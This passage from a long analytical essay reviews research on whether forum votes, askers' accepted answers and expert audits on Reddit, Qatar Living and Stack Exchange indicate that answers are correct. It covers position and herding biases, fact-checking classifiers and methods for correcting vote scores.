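A more recent audit was much less favourable. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessed replies on r/AskDocs, a Reddit board where people ask doctors and other users medical questions. On 3 June 2025 they took the 50 newest health questions and, for each, the most upvoted reply from a user with a "Physician" tag, which moderators give to people who submit proof of their credentials. Four doctors then rated the replies in ten areas, such as accuracy, safety, completeness, empathy and the use of references.

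In nine of the ten areas, at least 45% of the doctors' ratings of the Reddit replies were negative. The doctors also rated answers to the same questions from two chatbots, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than 90% of the ratings for each chatbot's accuracy were positive. The Reddit replies did significantly worse than the chatbots on accuracy, and also did worse in every other area except references, where the results were similar.

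These ratings don't mean that almost half of the replies were wrong. The assessors began at the lowest rating and moved up only if an answer met the criteria for a higher one, so a single serious shortcoming could keep an otherwise good reply from a higher rating. The researchers also designed the rubric for AI systems, which can easily write long, sympathetic answers. A doctor who replies to a stranger in two sentences may be correct and still lose marks for completeness and empathy.

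The audit also provides little evidence about upvotes. The doctors did not rate replies with fewer upvotes, and the questions were so new that even the top replies had probably collected few votes. The researchers included the Reddit replies as examples of what the public can find, not as a test of doctors or voting.

### Votes on vaccine posts and heart videos

Other health research has recorded votes and accuracy without connecting them. *Using Machine Learning–Based Approaches for the Detection and Classification of Human Papillomavirus* (2021) analyses 28,121 Reddit posts about the HPV vaccine from 2007 to 2017. Three people labelled a random sample of 2,200 posts, with only moderate agreement, and classed 18% as misinformation. The full collection received 207,651 upvotes and 10,700 downvotes, so about 95% of votes were upvotes, but these totals don't show whether misinformation received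 a smaller share of upvotes than other posts.

*Assessment of YouTube Videos in Patient Education for Coronary Artery Disease* (2024) compares approval with quality in videos about heart disease rather than forum answers. The correlation with a video's rated quality was −0.068 for likes and 0.03 for views, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Likes are therefore a poor way to choose among such videos. Forum votes may be a better guide, because readers can compare several answers to one question on the same page, while a video's likes depend heavily on how many people happen to see it.

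### The asker's favourite and the assessors' grades

Acceptance raises the separate question of whether one asker can pick out the best answer. NTCIR, a series of research contests on search technology, provided some evidence in 2010. Contestants had to build programs that ranked answers from Yahoo! Chiebukuro, the Japanese version of Yahoo! Answers. For each question in the data, the asker had chosen one "best answer". NTCIR (2010) warned contestants that this was the asker's favourite and not necessarily the highest-quality answer. The organisers therefore hired four assessors to grade every answer independently of the asker's choice, and combined the grades by majority vote.

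Song, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Microsoft Research Asia with Redmond at the NTCIR-8 Community QA Pilot Task*, report the grades for the 1,500 test questions. An average thread had about five answers:

| Grade | Answers per thread | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant | 1.87 | 38% |
| Relevant | 1.94 | 39% |
| Partially relevant | 1.12 | 23% |
| Not relevant | 0.03 | 1% |

Almost every answer was at least partly relevant, which is a good sign for the forum. But the asker could choose only one answer per thread, and threads had an average of 1.87 top-grade answers. Even if every asker had chosen a top-grade answer, 47% of the top-grade answers (0.87 of 1.87) would have been left unmarked. This is another reason not to treat a missing mark as evidence that an answer is bad.

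Song and colleagues took this into account when they trained their own ranking program. Labelling the chosen answers good and all others bad would have taught the program that many excellent answers were bad, so one of their methods assumed only that the chosen answer was better than the others in its own thread. They acknowledged that this assumption could also be wrong, since the asker may have passed over the best answer, but they expected it to cause fewer mistakes.

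The assessors graded relevance and general quality, not truth, so a false reply like the Qatar Living one about nine-month visas could receive a high grade.

Combining several people's judgements, as the NTCIR organisers did, can improve accuracy. In *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*, Su, Pavlov and colleagues paid online workers to do simple tasks with known answers, such as deciding whether two records described the same hotel or finding the brand in a product description. They ran 11 experiments of 300 questions each, with three or five workers answering every question. The majority answer was more accurate than the average individual answer in all 11 experiments, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

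That favours voting in general, but these workers had advantages that forum voters lack. The tasks required no special knowledge, and the workers answered separately. They were also told they would be paid only if they agreed with the majority, which gave them a reason to be careful. Forum voters can see an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it, so a hundred upvotes may represent far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

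### Why the error rates cannot be averaged

A single study can produce several error rates for forum answers, so these findings are hard to combine into one. In the data of Cole and colleagues, the same assessments of 25 threads give three different rates. Assessors judged the information inaccurate in 14% of assessments. At least one assessor called the information inaccurate in 6 of the threads (24%), but only one thread (4%) was judged inaccurate by more than half of its assessors.

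The rating scale can affect the results as much as the answers do. Cole's assessors gave the middle score of 3 in 137 of their 393 ratings, more than a third. Cornelisse and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral option, so their assessors had to rate such cases as positive or negative. Other scales have no dividing line between right and wrong. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms* (2026), four psychiatrists rated 25 posts from a Polish drug forum on a scale from 13 to 65, and the average was 35.67. That average can't show what share of the posts were false, especially as the score also covers safety and personal experience.

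Researchers also sample different kinds of answers. Sachdeva and colleagues took the top answers to questions on many subjects, Cornelisse and colleagues took doctors' replies to new questions, and Chen and colleagues took Java answers that contained duplicated security code. Forums also contain many replies that make no factual claim. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (2018) counts 650 replies to health questions on the parenting site What to Expect. In 278 of them (43%), the writer offered support, asked a follow-up question or made a comment, sometimes alongside advice. Including replies that only offer sympathy lowers the error rate an auditor finds, even though the advice is the same.

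Comparing approved answers with other answers within one study avoids most of these problems, because the same judges apply the same standard to both groups. A strict judge will find more errors in both, but that doesn't necessarily change which group has fewer. Among the expert audits described here, only the one by Xu and colleagues compares more upvoted human answers with less upvoted ones, and its 65 pairs measure which answer experts prefer, not which is true.

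## Which features predict that an answer is true

Experts can check a few hundred answers at most, which is too few to help much in choosing millions of texts. Researchers have therefore looked for features that a program can measure, such as an answer's length, its author's record or how often the rest of the forum repeats its claim. Most have tried to predict which answer the asker will accept or readers will upvote, because forums already record both. Few have tried to predict which answers are true, because someone must first check by hand every answer used to train the predictor.

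### Predicting which answer the asker will accept

*Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that four features best distinguished accepted Stack Overflow answers from the rest: how soon the answer followed the question, the author's reputation, the amount of code, and how closely the answer's text resembled the question's. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) also uses an answer's score and the number of answers in the thread. It ranks answers by length, longest first, on the assumption that longer answers are more accurate and elaborate. It also ranks them by speed, fastest first, because earlier research had found that the accepted answer is often the fastest of several good-enough ones.

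These features can predict acceptance without indicating truth. If two people post the same correct fix, one after ten minutes and the other after three hours, the asker is more likely to accept the earlier one. A question's only answer is also more likely to be accepted than one of five, but the number of answers doesn't affect whether it is true. Reputation is a partly circular predictor because it consists of points from earlier votes and acceptances, and in the security studies it was at best a weak sign that code was safe.

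Burghardt and colleagues question whether acceptance is a good measure of an answer's quality. They presume that askers are worse than voters at recognising a correct answer and so rely more on shortcuts, such as an answer's position on the page. A program trained to predict acceptance would then reproduce those shortcuts.

Even a perfect predictor of acceptance would identify true answers no better than acceptance itself does. Askers in the Java security sample accepted secure and insecure answers at almost the same rate, so predicting their choices perfectly would be almost useless for finding secure code.

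### What counted as true on Qatar Living

In a 2018 study, Mihaylova and colleagues tried to predict whether answers on the Qatar Living forum were true. They used 71 factual questions, leaving out requests for opinions and questions with several parts, and considered only answers that earlier assessors had judged relevant. Four people labelled each of the 249 answers independently and then discussed it until they agreed. The researchers didn't use paid online workers because, after a pilot, they couldn't be sure such workers would look for evidence in trusted sources.

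| Label | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | 128 | The vaccinations needed for Doha depend on where you come from |
| False | 22 | You can bring pit bulls to Qatar (the country bans them) |
| Partially true | 38 | People play table tennis at a certain bowling centre on Thursdays and Fridays (a source confirmed the place but not the days) |
| Conditionally true | 16 | A wife without a document from her employer can come on a family visa |
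| Author unsure | 26 | "That's what I heard" |
| Not factual | 19 | It's better to buy a new one |

Only 9% of these answers were plainly false, but 49% were not fully true. The researchers used their program to separate the 128 true answers from the other 121. This is not quite the same as telling truth from falsehood, since fewer than one in five of the 121 were false. A program could do well by recognising opinions, guesses and incomplete answers while missing most of the false ones.

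### How accurate each group of features was

The researchers trained a standard classifier on the answers to 70 of the 71 questions, tested it on the answers to the remaining one, and repeated this for every question. The classifier never trained on answers from the thread it was labelling. They tested each group of features separately. The numbers of correctly labelled answers in the table below are calculated from the error measures that the study reports.

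| Features | Accuracy | True answers labelled correctly (of 128) | Other answers labelled correctly (of 121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar posts across the forum | 65.5% | 85 | 78 |
| Similar pages on the web | 63.5% | 115 | 43 |
| Wording | 60.6% | 87 | 64 |
| Articles by trusted users | 60.2% | 77 | 73 |
| Word meanings learned from the forum | 59.4% | 83 | 65 |
| Surface signs of credibility | 56.2% | 86 | 54 |
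| Similar answers in the same thread | 53.4% | 91 | 42 |
| Word meanings learned from news | 52.6% | 74 | 57 |
| Author's activity | 42.6% | 105 | 1 |
| Subjects the author posts about | 42.6% | 105 | 1 |
| Relevance of the author's past answers | 28.9% | 40 | 32 |
| Calling every answer true | 51.4% | 128 | 0 |
| Best combination | 72.3% | 101 | 79 |

With only 249 answers, each accuracy figure could easily be off by six percentage points, and probably more, because answers in the same thread tend to be right or wrong together. The difference between forum support and web support is therefore too small to show which predicts truth better. Both did clearly better than calling every answer true.

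### Support from the forum and the web

To find support for an answer, the program built a search query from five to ten important words in the question and answer. It then measured how closely the results resembled the question, the answer and the two together. For example, when one user asked whether Qatar's National Day was 18 December and another said yes, the search found a local site that gave the same date. The program kept only pages related to Qatar and treated official and news sites separately from forums.

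This method measures resemblance, and two sentences can resemble each other closely while disagreeing, as "the maximum is nine months" and "the maximum is six months" do. Web support illustrates the problem, because the program accepted 115 of the 128 true answers but also 78 of the 121 others. Many answers about life in Qatar will resemble some page about Qatar, whether or not that page confirms them.

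Searching the forum itself gave more balanced results. One plausible reason is that people repeatedly ask the same questions about visas and schools, and correct answers recur more often than any particular mistake. Searching the forum would fail wherever its users share a misconception. Support from the same thread was much less useful, at 53.4%, perhaps because a thread contains too few answers to outweigh one another's errors. The thread features also included an answer's position, on the assumption that later answers are more likely to be up to date. Programs that predict whether an answer will be accepted favour early answers instead.

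The program also compared answers with 5,230 articles by 38 trusted users of the forum, on subjects such as visas and employment law. An extra step estimated whether a sentence in an article implied the answer. In one thread, someone looking for a French-speaking nursery was told that Doha had a French school. The program's top match was a sentence about a preschool that gives French lessons. It ranked a sentence mentioning two French schools third, though that sentence confirms the claim more directly. When the researchers removed both the query-writing step and the extra step, accuracy fell by about 15 points, below what it would have been if every answer had been called true.

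### Wording and the problem of unsure authors

The wording features were counts of words that signal certainty, doubt, opinion or emotion, such as "know", "think", "must" and "never". The most useful were strongly subjective words, followed by verbs such as "manage" and "neglect", which imply that something did or didn't happen. The wording features predicted whether an answer was true with 60.6% accuracy, which seems to suggest that true answers are worded differently from false ones.

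But part of this result is circular. The researchers put all 26 answers that sounded unsure in the negative class, including any that were correct. One was "Possible only if government employed. That's what I heard." A program that detects phrases like "I heard" will match that label whether or not the answer is true. Similarly, the 19 answers that weren't factual include opinions and advice, which naturally contain subjective words.

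Together these make up 45 of the 121 negative answers, enough to account for the whole effect. Using the wording features, the program correctly labelled 64 negative answers. If those included all 45, it caught only 19 of the other 76 (25%) while wrongly rejecting 32% of the true answers, so it would not have helped find false or incomplete claims. The study doesn't break the results down by label, so the real figure could be higher than 25%. Still, this experiment doesn't establish that confident answers are more often true.

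The credibility features, taken from research on Twitter, included the number of links, smileys, exclamation marks and pronouns. They reached only 56.2%. Mihaylova and colleagues note that these features were meant to be used with others, such as an account's age and followers.

### Why the author's record did not help

The three groups of features about authors performed worst. One recorded how much a person posted, when, and how long they had been a member. Another counted their answers in each of the forum's 197 categories. For the third, the researchers ran an existing program over two million Qatar Living answers to estimate how many of each author's posts were relevant. The researchers say these features performed poorly because none of them measured whether the author's earlier answers were true.

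That explains why the features might be useless, but predictions from useless features should be right about half the time, not 29% or 43% of the time. The activity and subject features also produced the same totals, which would be a strange coincidence if the program had used them. More likely, it made no use of them and predicted whichever label was slightly more common in its training data, usually "true". Setting aside a thread full of true answers for testing left true answers without a majority in the training data, so the program predicted "not true" for that thread.

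A similar effect may explain part of the 28.9% for relevance. Reversing every guess would give 71% accuracy, but 71 threads are too few to conclude that people with a record of relevant answers are unusually unreliable. When the researchers used the same features to rank the answers, all three groups of features did slightly better than chronological order, scoring 67 to 69 out of 100 against 64. The experiment gives no good reason to trust an answer because its author is active or usually relevant, but it doesn't prove that an author's record is worthless. A record of checked, correct answers might work much better, and the researchers suggested building one. None of the features included votes, so the study can't show whether upvotes would have helped.

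### Combining the features

The best combination was right 72.3% of the time. Of the 143 answers it labelled true, 101 (71%) were fully true, compared with 51% of all the answers. Fully true answers were about 2.3 times as likely as the others to be labelled true (the likelihood ratio). Choosing answers this way is an improvement, but the training set would still contain many that were false, incomplete or mere opinion. These figures may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the combination for accuracy, and tuning on so few answers can fit it to chance patterns.

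*Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information* (Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on the same 249 answers, reached 68.3% accuracy with a program that combined a small neural network with the earlier type of classifier. Accuracy fell to 57.4% without the context features, which measure support from the thread, the wider forum and the trusted users' articles. It fell only to 65.9% without the features describing how the sentences of an answer relate to one another, such as by contrast or cause. These two groups of features alone gave 63.5%.

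This supports the conclusion that other people's writing is more informative than the answer's own text, but it isn't independent confirmation because both studies used the same answers and largely the same features.

### The SemEval contest

In 2019, Mihaylova and colleagues made the problem Task 8 of SemEval, a series of public contests in language technology. Entrants' programs had to label Qatar Living answers as true, false or non-factual. "False" again included partially true, conditionally true and unsure answers, and "non-factual" now included answers that earlier assessors had judged irrelevant.

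The organisers labelled the data in stages and released everything they had, without balancing the labels. As a result, the test answers looked very different from the training answers:

| Label | Training answers | Test answers |
|---|---|---|
| True | 166 (34%) | 34 (11%) |
| False | 135 (27%) | 45 (15%) |
| Non-factual | 194 (39%) | 231 (75%) |

It is unclear whether any of the 11 entries was more accurate than calling every answer non-factual. The organisers report that none was, giving that strategy an accuracy of 83.0%, against 81.5% for the winner and 79.1% for the runner-up. But by their own label counts, the strategy would be right only 74.5% of the time, less often than either of those entries. Its F1 score, which gives the three labels equal weight, also fits 74.5% and not 83.0%. The entrants' accuracies don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 310, so the organisers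 may have scored a different set of answers from the one they counted.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that calls every answer non-factual never identifies a true or false one. Average recall is the share of each label's answers that a program finds, averaged over the three labels. Calling everything non-factual scores 0.333 on this measure. The runner-up, ColumbiaNLP, scored 0.635, so it had clearly learned to distinguish the labels to some extent.

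It may have learned something that had little to do with truth. A program that recognised every non-factual answer and guessed at random between true and false for the rest would score about 0.667, higher than any entry. These scores are therefore no evidence that the programs could tell a true claim from a false one.

The winning program, from the Chinese company Autohome, used BERT, a language model of the time, and took the question's category and the answerer's username as input along with the text. ColumbiaNLP continued training a language model on Qatar Living posts and compared each answer with the others in its thread, assuming that bad answers would stand out. Some entries also used answers' ratings, but the organisers' report doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. These programs are much weaker than the chatbots of 2026, many of which can search official sources, so the contest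 is a poor guide to how well a current model could check the same answers.

### What predicts approval on Stack Exchange

A far larger study from October 2026 returns to predicting approval, using modern language models. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compares three ways of predicting acceptances, bounties and votes. The first uses only features that a program can compute. The second adds a language model's scores for each answer on written criteria, such as whether an argument is clear. The third uses a language model trained directly on the answers and their outcomes, with or without the criteria scores.

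Each result below is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some figures for programs come from a different set of test answers, so small differences within a row mean little.

| What the method predicts | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Language model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
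| Stack Overflow acceptance | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stack Overflow bounty | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Stack Overflow votes | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics acceptance | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics bounty | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics votes | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

People can put into words most of what the trained model can predict. The written criteria and programs together account for about 90% of the model's advantage over chance on Stack Overflow, and about three quarters for Mathematics votes.

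The programs in the table seldom check whether an answer is correct. Across all the subjects in the study, 918 of the 940 computed features describe the surface of a text, such as its length, structure and readability. Only 17 test something by running it, and all of those apply to proposed code changes on GitHub, not to Stack Overflow answers. A score of 0.64 on Stack Overflow therefore doesn't mean that the accepted code worked.

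Separate checks built for Mathematics answers barely beat chance, scoring 0.512 for predicting acceptance and 0.511 for predicting votes, and adding them to the surface features didn't help. Written criteria did better. The strongest were whether every inference was justified, whether the argument was brief and clear, and whether it had hidden assumptions. A language model judging answers on these criteria may be responding partly to how rigorous an answer sounds.

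This doesn't prove that mathematicians on the site ignore errors, because the checks may miss most mistakes. A program can't easily verify an argument written in ordinary prose. Also, if most answers on the site are correct, correctness can't do much to distinguish winning answers from losing ones.

Correctness was easier to check on Art of Problem Solving, a forum for contest mathematics where many problems have an official answer. The researchers' program could extract a final answer from 65% of the solutions to these problems, and 76% of the extracted answers matched the official one. A match helped to predict whether a solution used the same approach as the site's reference solution (0.649), but it did not improve predictions that already used the surface features. The researchers infer that those features already reflect correctness. This is plausible because complete solutions look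 different from fragments and wrong turns, but the researchers tested predictions of a solution's approach rather than its correctness.

### How an answer's age distorts the comparison

Earlier answers tend to get higher scores, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats votes as judgements of quality. The researchers compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same Mathematics question. The earlier answer scored higher in 67.3% of pairs, and in 76.4% of those where the scores differed by at least 5. The longer answer scored higher only 52.9% of the time. The researchers say the same problem applies to Stack Overflow, but give figures only for Mathematics.

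Earlier answers get more votes than later ones within the same thread, so the question's difficulty or popularity can't explain the difference. Earlier answers have had longer to collect votes, and readers can see them before others are posted. Some of the advantage could still be deserved, since people who know a subject well may answer sooner. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

Differences between questions can also mislead a model. In an early version of the vote data, a simple model given only the question could predict whether the answer was popular with a score of 0.65. Adding the answer's text raised this only to 0.68. The researchers then matched popular and unpopular answers by year and by how likely their questions were to attract popular answers. After this, the question alone predicted popularity no better than chance, while the answer's text scored 0.62. Even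 these figures overstate how well the models predict popularity, because the data compare accepted answers with a vote score of at least 3 to answers with a vote score of 0 or less, and omit everything in between.

To see how much the trained language model still depended on timing and similar circumstances, the researchers adjusted its scores for 36 features they considered irrelevant to quality. The most influential included the number of answers and whether an answer came first. The model's performance fell from 0.644 to 0.579 for acceptance and from 0.654 to 0.578 for votes. The adjustment probably also removes some of the effect of real quality, if better answers tend to come first. But apart from those circumstances, the text of a Mathematics answer gives only a modest indication of whether people will approve of it.

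Popularity can also change the text. Words such as "edit", "added" and "my comment" were more common in the high-scoring Mathematics answers, because popular answers attract comments and their authors revise them. The researchers left these words in the data. A model trained on such data to recognise good answers may therefore favour answers that contain "edit", even though the word is a result of their popularity rather than a cause of it.

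## How people vote, and why votes can drift from correctness

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote can be much more likely to be right than any one voter, provided that voters judge independently and are right more often than not. Forum voters often don't meet these conditions. They can see an answer's score and position before they read it, and experiments show that both can affect how people vote.

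### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem assumes that people vote for one of two options, only one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

Suppose there are 11 voters, each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. For any number k,

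probability that exactly k voters are right = (number of ways to pick k voters from 11) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k)

Adding up the results for k = 6 to 11 gives the majority about a 75% chance of being right, well above the 60% of a single voter. With 101 voters, the chance would be about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

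In the two table rows where voters share a misconception or copy each other, they are still right 60% of the time on average.

| | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent voters, each right 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| Independent voters, each right 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |
| Voters who share a misconception on a fifth of questions | 74% | 80% |
| Voters who each have a 50% chance of copying the first voter | 62% | 60% |

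In the misconception row, voters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where the misconception applies. A small crowd does almost as well as before. Extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the misconception questions, so a large crowd gets nearly all of them wrong. It gets nearly all the other questions right, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 80%.

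Copying does more damage because when the first voter is wrong, so many others repeat the mistake that the rest can seldom outvote them. With copying, the majority of eleven voters is only slightly more likely to be right than a single voter, and the majority of 101 is no more likely to be right than a single voter.

Another possible problem with popular threads is that they attract people who know less about the subject. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time form a correct majority about 90% of the time. If eight people who are guessing join them, the majority is correct 72% of the time.

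Unlike jurors, forum readers vote only if they feel like it, can upvote several answers, and may upvote an answer because it was useful or funny. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore shows only that votes could indicate truth under the right conditions.

### The effects of position, length and acceptance

In 2016, Burghardt and colleagues studied 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities to find out what makes people choose one answer over another. They kept only questions with at least two answers, one of them accepted. For each vote or acceptance, they reconstructed the page as it was just before, including every answer's position, score, length and age, and its author's reputation.

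They then fitted a penalised logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the chance that someone chooses an answer when the other features stay the same. The penalty shrinks the weights of features that add little, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. The researchers put all the features on a similar scale so that they could compare the weights, and fitted a separate model for each number of answers on a page, from two to 20.

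The two most important features were an answer's position on the page and its share of the total words in the thread's answers. Both influenced askers more than voters. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text made little difference. The displayed score also had little effect of its own, though it largely determined position.

An answer with a large share of words may attract votes because it fills more of the screen, or because it is more thorough than the others. Burghardt and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the total number of words had a slightly negative effect once the model included word share. This isn't conclusive, since an answer that is more thorough than the others will usually also be longer. In the pairs of Mathematics answers described earlier, the longer one had hardly any advantage, so the advantage of length can't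 be large everywhere.

Voters tended to prefer the answer that the asker would later accept, so voters and askers seem to value some of the same things. That preference grew after the acceptance, which may be partly because the sites at the time pinned accepted answers to the top. But a vote that repeats the asker's judgement adds no more evidence than the copied votes in the table.

The effects of position, word share and acceptance all grew with the number of answers on the page, and people's choices became easier to predict. Readers may take more shortcuts when they have more to read, or the people who vote in long threads may be less careful to begin with. In either case, votes in long threads reveal less about the text, which matters for choosing training data because questions with many answers tend to be the popular ones. The researchers think it unlikely that the effects grew because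 later answers improve on earlier ones and deserve their votes, since the order in which answers were posted mattered little, and mattered less as threads grew.

The study measures behaviour and has no labels for which answers were correct, so it can't show how often these shortcuts led people to a wrong answer. It also can't fully separate the effect of an answer's position from that of its quality, because answers near the top had usually got there by winning earlier votes, and some had surely won them by being better.

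### Position when the order is arbitrary

*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) reports an experiment with paid online workers. The researchers asked each worker to choose the most correct answer to ten questions from English Language Learners, a Stack Exchange site. Workers saw either two or eight real answers to each question. One group of 270 saw the answers in random order without scores. Another group of 228 saw the highest-scoring answer first, but the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

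With the fake scores, workers chose the upper of two answers 58% of the time, and one of the top four out of eight 68% of the time. Both figures would be about 50% if position had no effect. Without scores, workers still preferred answers near the top of a list of eight, but when there were only two, they more often chose the lower one. The fake scores had no detectable effect beyond that of position, but the experiment was a poor test of this because the highest score always came first.

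The researchers then looked at real votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. When two answers were visible, voters favoured the upper one almost exactly as much as the workers had. Because the workers' lists were in arbitrary order, the researchers suggest that position may matter more than quality in most real threads, which have few answers. The match doesn't prove this, since real voters could have preferred the upper answer because it was better. On pages with eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more strongly than the workers did, so quality may explain more of the preference there.

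The workers' choices also depended on the text. When the researchers averaged over positions, the answers popular with one group were mostly popular with the other, with correlations of 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight. People can therefore agree about which answers are better even when position affects their choices, though their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

Better evidence about real voters comes from a change in how Stack Exchange ordered answers with the same score. Until August 2009 it listed the oldest first, and afterwards it put them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman compared votes on tied pairs of Stack Overflow answers before and after the change. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, its share of the votes was about 45% under the old rule and 35%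 under the new one. Since a random order puts it first only half the time, its share when it came second must have been around 25%, so moving up one place could nearly double an answer's chance of getting the vote.

The older answer got less than half of the votes on those crowded pages, even when it came first. Perhaps the newer answer was often better, since it had reached the same score in less time. An earlier study of the same change found no significant effect of position, apparently because it pooled pages with few answers and pages with many.

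In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate the influence of an answer's position from that of its early votes on the English, Mathematics and Super User Stack Exchange sites. Ordinary regression tends to exaggerate herding, the tendency to follow earlier voters, because a good answer gets upvotes both early and late even if nobody copies anyone. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that requires something that changes an answer's early score and position but has no other effect on its later votes. They chose how soon the answer followed the question and the order in which it arrived.

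With this method, Dev and colleagues found that ordinary regression overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and underestimated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. In a separate analysis, gold badges, which are rare awards displayed beside an author's name, also attracted votes, while reputation points had only a small effect. The estimates for position and early votes depend on the assumption that an answer's timing is unrelated to its quality, which is doubtful because experts may answer first. The researchers adjusted for the author's reputation, but that is a crude measure of expertise.

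### Experiments with random votes

The clearest evidence of herding comes from researchers who cast votes at random. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a site where people share and discuss news. The researchers started some comments with an upvote and others with a downvote, and left the rest alone.

According to MIT News, researchers gave fake upvotes or downvotes to randomly chosen comments on a website. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment with a fake upvote than one without a fake vote, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Since the comments were chosen at random, quality can't explain the difference. Position probably can't either, because the site sorted comments by age, not score. Comments with a fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who apparently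 wanted to correct it, and their final ratings hardly changed.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team concluded the fake upvotes worked at least partly by changing people's opinions. The upvotes could instead have drawn in people who upvote everything, but the team followed the same users over time and found little sign that a different kind of person was voting.

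Herding also depended on the topic: it occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Stack Overflow's voters may therefore be less prone to herding than other people, though commenting on technology news is very different from judging whether a piece of code works.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly upvoted or downvoted some new posts and comments, left others alone as a control group, and recorded the scores four days later. They subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A downvote lowered the final score by 5%.

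The results differed for comments, which are closer to forum answers. A downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37% on average, while an upvote had no significant effect on the average. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a busy thread one early downvote may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays by default. If so, few readers would see the comment, so they would be unlikely to correct the downvote as readers did on the news site.

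The comment results are less reliable than the post results. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, but 35,704 got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got neither. An imbalance this large is unlikely to be chance, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The averages also depend heavily on a few very popular comments, since most comments got no votes.

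These experiments show that votes can change for reasons unrelated to the content, but none tested whether voters favour true or false statements. If the first votes go equally to true and false answers, herding adds noise and pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. The ratio falls below 1 only if something, possibly confident wording, attracts voters to wrong answers in particular. Herding can also favour true answers if the first voters know the subject well.

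Other research on Reddit gives reason to doubt that scores reflect careful judgement. Dev and colleagues describe a study in which players of an online game called GuessTheKarma chose between pairs of images without seeing their scores or rankings. Reddit scores did not predict the players' preferences very well. Another study they cite found that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on, so those votes are hardly evidence that an article is accurate.

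### Correcting scores for position and herding

Researchers who know how position and earlier votes affect voters can try to remove those effects from the scores. *Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) proposed a method called the Chinese Voting Process, which uses the order in which votes arrive. Suppose one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while another gets alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both end with a score of zero. But the first person to downvote the first answer had to disagree with every earlier voter. Lee and colleagues consider that a harder decision, so their method gives the vote more weight and rates the answer slightly lower.

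Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, developed this into a method that corrects for position and herding together. It estimates how people would have voted if every answer had been in the same position with the same mix of earlier votes. The model gives the probability that a vote on an answer is an upvote:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

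The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. R is the share of the answer's earlier votes that were positive, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its position, with 1 at the top. λ, ν and β measure how strongly voters respond to each of these. The remaining term, q, is what the researchers call the answer's quality. A computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded sequence of votes, penalizing extreme ones.

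Suppose β is 2 and earlier votes and length have no effect. The position term then adds 1 for the top answer and 0.2 for the answer in ninth place. If 80% of the votes on each are upvotes, the lower answer must have a higher q, because it got the same share of upvotes with a smaller position term. If the lower answer were at the top, about 90% of its votes would be upvotes.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial votes for answers whose quality they had set. It recovered the correct ranking better than raw scores did, but they had generated the votes with their own model, so this mainly shows that the calculation works. They then applied it to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. The true quality of these answers was unknown, so they estimated it in two ways, from how positive the comments on an answer were and from how helpful GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated it.

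The table shows how well raw and corrected scores matched each substitute on some of the sites. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Site or topic | Comments: raw | Comments: corrected | GPT-4o: raw | GPT-4o: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React (a Stack Overflow topic) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
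| Politics | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
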